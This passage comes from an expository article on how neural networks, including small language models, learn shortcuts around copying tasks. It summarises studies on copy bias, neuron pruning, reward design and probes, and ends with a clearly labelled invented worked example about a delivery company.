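In the 1K column, the RoPE model scored 99.6% on strings like those in its training but 21.6% on strings with nested repeats. The first score therefore didn't show that the model had learned to copy, and a similar score could mislead anyone who uses copying as an auxiliary task.

The two models scored about the same on common-sense questions (45.9% for RoPE and 46.8% for 2D-RoPE). An existing eight-billion-parameter Qwen model still failed after the same copying practice, so practice alone doesn't explain the improvement. 2D-RoPE lost most of its advantage without line breaks, but a variant that learns where rows begin also worked with a different separator.

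Matching the context is sometimes the right rule. In Kawata and colleagues' task, position was the shortcut and matching was the core rule. The company's network also has to match items by name, because their order varies. A test of copying therefore needs cases where the right and wrong rules produce different copies, such as repeated sequences when position matters and shuffled items when names matter.

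### Copying where the network should calculate

A model can also copy accurately when it should not be copying. In *The Readout Shortcut*, Liu (2026) tested small Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, with one to three billion parameters, on school arithmetic problems. The models wrote out their reasoning and then gave a final answer. Even when that answer was wrong, it matched the last number in the reasoning at least 90% of the time.

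This could be harmless, because a model may do the calculation while writing its reasoning and then only need to copy the result. To find out, Liu took problems that the models had solved, edited their reasoning, and had them write only the final answer. For example, if the reasoning were "3 × 12 = 36 eggs, 36 − 10 = 26, so the answer is 26", an edit might change the last 26 to 31 or cut the text off after 36. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Each row uses a slightly different set of problems.

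| Reasoning the model received | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6% | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| Correct steps, wrong final number | 7.6% | 8.4% | 1.0% |
| Correct steps, final number removed | 39.9% | 18.3% | 5.8% |
| Wrong steps, correct final number | 100% | 99.1% | 58.0% |
| Original | 100% | 99.6% | 60.4% |

With the final number removed, Qwen could often complete the calculation. With a wrong number there, it nearly always failed, although it had the same correct steps. About three-quarters of the problems that the models solved without the final number could be finished with one more operation. (Gemma's scores are low even with the original reasoning because it coped poorly with the format of the test.)

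The shortcut depends on wording as well as position. Qwen copied a wrong number 89% of the time after "the answer is", but only 21% of the time after "Note:". Larger models also copied less often. When Liu added a wrong number at the end, the small Qwen and Llama models copied it in 87–95% of cases, compared with about 10% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 5–32% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. These results suggest that the problem may shrink with model size, though they cover only two larger models.

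#### Neurons behind copying errors

Worked examples in a prompt can cause a similar error. If a prompt counts the vowels in two words, "Dolphin → 2, Beautiful → 5", and then asks about "Octopus", a model may answer 2 or 5 instead of 3. Ali, Wolf and Titov (2026), in *Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning through Neuron Pruning*, call a wrong answer a copying error if it matches the answer to one of the examples. With two examples, 50% of the mistakes made by an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model were copying errors. If a model chose evenly among the seven wrong numbers from 1 to 8, 29% of its mistakes would match an example by chance, so some copying errors may not result from copying.

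To find the neurons responsible, the researchers gradually raised each neuron's weights from zero to their trained values and measured how much this favoured the examples' answers over the correct one. They did this on 300 vowel-counting prompts and used another 100 to choose which layer to change and how many neurons to switch off. The same neurons also mattered in other tasks. On an object-counting task with four examples, switching them off reduced the share of Llama 3's mistakes that were copying errors from 24% to 15%.

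The gains were largest in small models with few examples. Given one example of capitalizing letters, OPT-350M's accuracy rose from 24% to 51% and GPT-2 Small's from 24% to 53%. Switching off the same number of random neurons gave 23% and 34%, so part of GPT-2's gain may not come from removing copying. The models kept most of their useful copying. In a Llama 3.1 model, accuracy at retrieving facts from long texts fell only from 98.4% to 98.2%. But Llama 3's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose by 12%.

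Copying may be easier to turn on than off. In *To Copy or Not to Copy*, Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026) added a vector to a model's internal representation to make it either copy a false fact from the prompt or recall the true one from memory. They could induce copying with a strength of 3, at several places in the prompt. Restoring recall took a strength of 30, worked only when they added the vector at the false answer, and made the text less fluent. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) found that models also have neurons that normally suppress copying from the prompt.

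### Rewarding a model for using evidence

Training can discourage this sort of copying, but a badly chosen reward makes it worse. Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *Copy Less, Ground More* that seven language models copied large parts of long prompts into their reasoning. The share of three-token sequences in the reasoning that also occurred in the prompt ranged from 20% to 44% for prompts of 8,000 tokens and reached 71% in one model at 64,000 tokens.

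In DeepSeek-V3.2, accuracy was 55–64% while the overlap in ten-token sequences stayed below 0.4, then fell to 11% and eventually zero as overlap rose. Correct answers went with more copying from the relevant evidence and less from the rest of the prompt. Fang and colleagues therefore trained models by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a problem several times and training favours the attempts with higher rewards. Their reward was

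R = R_acc + 0.1 × (overlap with evidence) − 0.3 × (overlap with the rest)

R_acc is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. If 30% of the sequences in an attempt come from the evidence and 40% from the rest of the prompt, the first overlap term adds 0.03 to the reward and the second subtracts 0.12. These amounts are small compared with the reward for a correct answer, but they can make some attempts score higher than others when every attempt is correct or every attempt is wrong.

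The table gives the average accuracy of a Qwen model with nine billion parameters on tests that were not part of its training.

| Reward | Up to 32,000 tokens | Up to 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer only | 78.5% | 70.2% |
| With evidence bonus | 73.4% | 61.9% |
| With bonus and penalty | 81.3% | 74.8% |

The bonus alone lowered the average accuracy of each of the three models Fang and colleagues trained. In the 35-billion-parameter model, it also doubled the length of the reasoning on one test, from 2,808 to 5,727 tokens. They conclude that the bonus encouraged copying from every part of the prompt. The model may instead have repeated the evidence without using it, which the formula rewards just as much.

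With both terms, overlap on that test fell from 35.7% to 27.0% and the reasoning became shorter. The penalty alone also failed, with the smaller model averaging 72.0% at 32,000 tokens. Penalising all irrelevant copying doesn't teach a model which evidence it needs, and rewarding overlap with the evidence doesn't teach it to reason from that evidence.

### Representing an element without using it

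A network may copy the right element by the right method without using that element in its main output. Classifiers trained in the ordinary way often have this problem. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) reports that they learn features of both the object and the background but weight them wrongly. Retraining only the last layer, on a small set of images where the background doesn't predict the label, can correct much of this. *Complexity Matters* (2024) traces the improvement to smaller weights on the neurons that represent the spurious feature.

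Retraining the last layer can therefore help distinguish two failures. If retraining sharply raises accuracy on conflict cases, the network already represented the core feature, but the old last layer didn't use it properly. If retraining doesn't help, the feature may be missing or too weak. *Freeze then Train* (2022) shows that this can happen when the core feature is noisier than the spurious one.

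A *probe* is a classifier trained to read information from a frozen network, as in the earlier check for spurious attributes. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, used probes on a vision transformer that counted black squares and rectangles. In the final layers, a probe could predict the total count from the vector at a single object with more than 90% accuracy. But replacing that vector with one from an image with a different count didn't change the network's answer.

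In the middle layers, by contrast, the probe did poorly, but the replacement could change the answer from 1 to 2, even though the object at that position was the same in both images. A test at one layer can therefore miss information that the network uses at another.

Networks that combine images and text can have a similar gap. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) examined 83 cases in which altering an image hardly affected a model's answer. In six models, probes on the image encoder distinguished altered from unaltered images with 72–79% accuracy. The gap between the probes' accuracy and the share of answers that changed was 66–71 percentage points. But if altered and unaltered images were equally common, a probe would get 50% by guessing and a model that never changed its answer would score zero, so the gap would be 50 points even if the encoder had no information about the change.

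*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) uses a counterexample to show another reason that comparing a probe with a network's top answer can mislead. In the delivery case, suppose a network always scores "accept" at 5, and scores "query" at 1 for complete deliveries and 4 for short ones. It accepts every delivery, but its "query" scores distinguish the two kinds perfectly. The information has reached the output, and the company could fix the decisions just by raising the score for "query".

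Removing or changing the information is a better test of whether a network uses it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes earlier work by Elazar and colleagues that removed the information a probe had found and measured the effect on the task. The probe's accuracy didn't reliably indicate how much the network needed the information. These experiments didn't involve auxiliary copying tasks, but a copying output is much like a probe trained alongside the network, so the same caution applies to its accuracy.

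### Four checks

Engineers can look for these problems by combining four checks. None is enough by itself.

| Check | Result if the shortcut has gone | Result if it remains or has moved |
|---|---|---|
| Compare with an unrelated copying task of equal size | Only the relevant task substantially raises accuracy on conflict cases | Neither task raises it, or both raise it equally |
| Test on conflict cases | Accuracy is close to that on typical cases in every subgroup | Accuracy is still low when the old spurious feature, or a new one, points the wrong way |
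| Remove the copying task and continue training | Accuracy on conflict cases stays level | It falls back towards the level without copying |
| Intervene on the new attention | Changing what it carries changes the main answer as expected | Only the copied output changes |

The two copying tasks being compared should have the same number of outputs, input lengths and weight in the loss. This is a stricter version of the control that Cai and colleagues used for addition. If both tasks help equally, the improvement probably comes from extra training or some other general effect, and the network may not be using the element it copies.

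The conflict cases should be new, because the engineers may have used the existing ones to choose λ. The new cases should also include conflicts for the copying task itself, such as repeated sequences or a misleading last number. Breaking down the results by other features of the input can reveal a replacement shortcut that doesn't show up in the average.

When the engineers remove the copying task, they should also train a second copy of the network for the same number of steps with the task still in place, so that they don't mistake the effect of longer training for the effect of removing the task. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) is the closest evidence to a direct experiment. It points out that retraining a last layer changes how much a spurious feature counts but leaves the feature in the representation. Training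 more layers may or may not suppress it. A relapse matters much more if the company updates the network every month than if nobody will train it again.

Interventions need a control too. When Liu switched off the five heads most involved in copying in the small Llama model, accuracy fell from 99% to 79%, while switching off five random heads had no effect. In Qwen, switching off the top five heads had no effect either, because many heads contributed to copying. It took 17 to cut accuracy by half. So if switching off a few heads has no effect, that doesn't show that the network doesn't use the copied element.

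The important information may also be in an unexpected place. Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026), in *Where To Look?*, found that the parts of an image representation that most influence an answer often lie outside the object in question. Engineers should try several layers and positions before concluding that a network doesn't use an element.

### An invented set of results

Suppose the company tests its networks on 1,000 new conflict cases, half complete deliveries from Harlow and half seriously short deliveries from other suppliers. The following results are invented averages over five random starts.

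| Training | Typical records | Conflict cases | Copying accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No copying | 97% | 22% | not applicable |
| Copying ordered quantities | 97% | 25% | 99% |
| Copying delivered quantities | 96% | 71% | 99% |

The relevant copying task raises accuracy on conflict cases by 49 points, compared with 3 for the unrelated one, so extra practice at copying doesn't explain the gain. The original shortcut seems to be almost gone. When the company replaces another supplier's name with Harlow and changes nothing else, the decision changes in 4% of records, compared with 78% without the copying task.

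But the average of 71% combines 93% on Harlow's complete deliveries with 49% on the short deliveries from other suppliers. The company divides the short deliveries into three equal groups by which line of the order is short. Accuracy is 92% when it is the first line, 29% when it is the second and 26% when it is the third. The clerks usually listed the most expensive item first, so most serious shortages in the old records were in the first line, and the network has replaced its earlier shortcut with relying mainly on that line.

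To find out whether the network fails to represent the later lines or fails to use them, the company runs complete deliveries through it. In each run, the company replaces the information the matching heads carry about one delivered quantity with the information they carried for a seriously short delivery.

| Replaced quantity | Copied number changes | Decision changes to "query" |
|---|---|---|
| First line | 97% | 90% |
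| Third line | 96% | 24% |

The network represents the third quantity well enough to copy it, but the decision rarely depends on it, so more copying practice probably wouldn't help.

Finally, the company trains one set of networks for five more passes on the decisions alone. Their accuracy falls from 71% to 38% on conflict cases and from 93% to 34% on Harlow's complete deliveries. Networks that continue copying still score 70% on conflict cases overall. The copying task had only suppressed the supplier shortcut, which returns when copying stops.

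The company should keep the copying task in every future round of training and shuffle the lines in both the real and the invented records. Shuffling doesn't affect the right decision, but it prevents the model from catching most serious shortages by reading only the first line. If this works, accuracy on short deliveries should be about the same whichever line is short, and replacing the third quantity should change the decision about as often as replacing the first.
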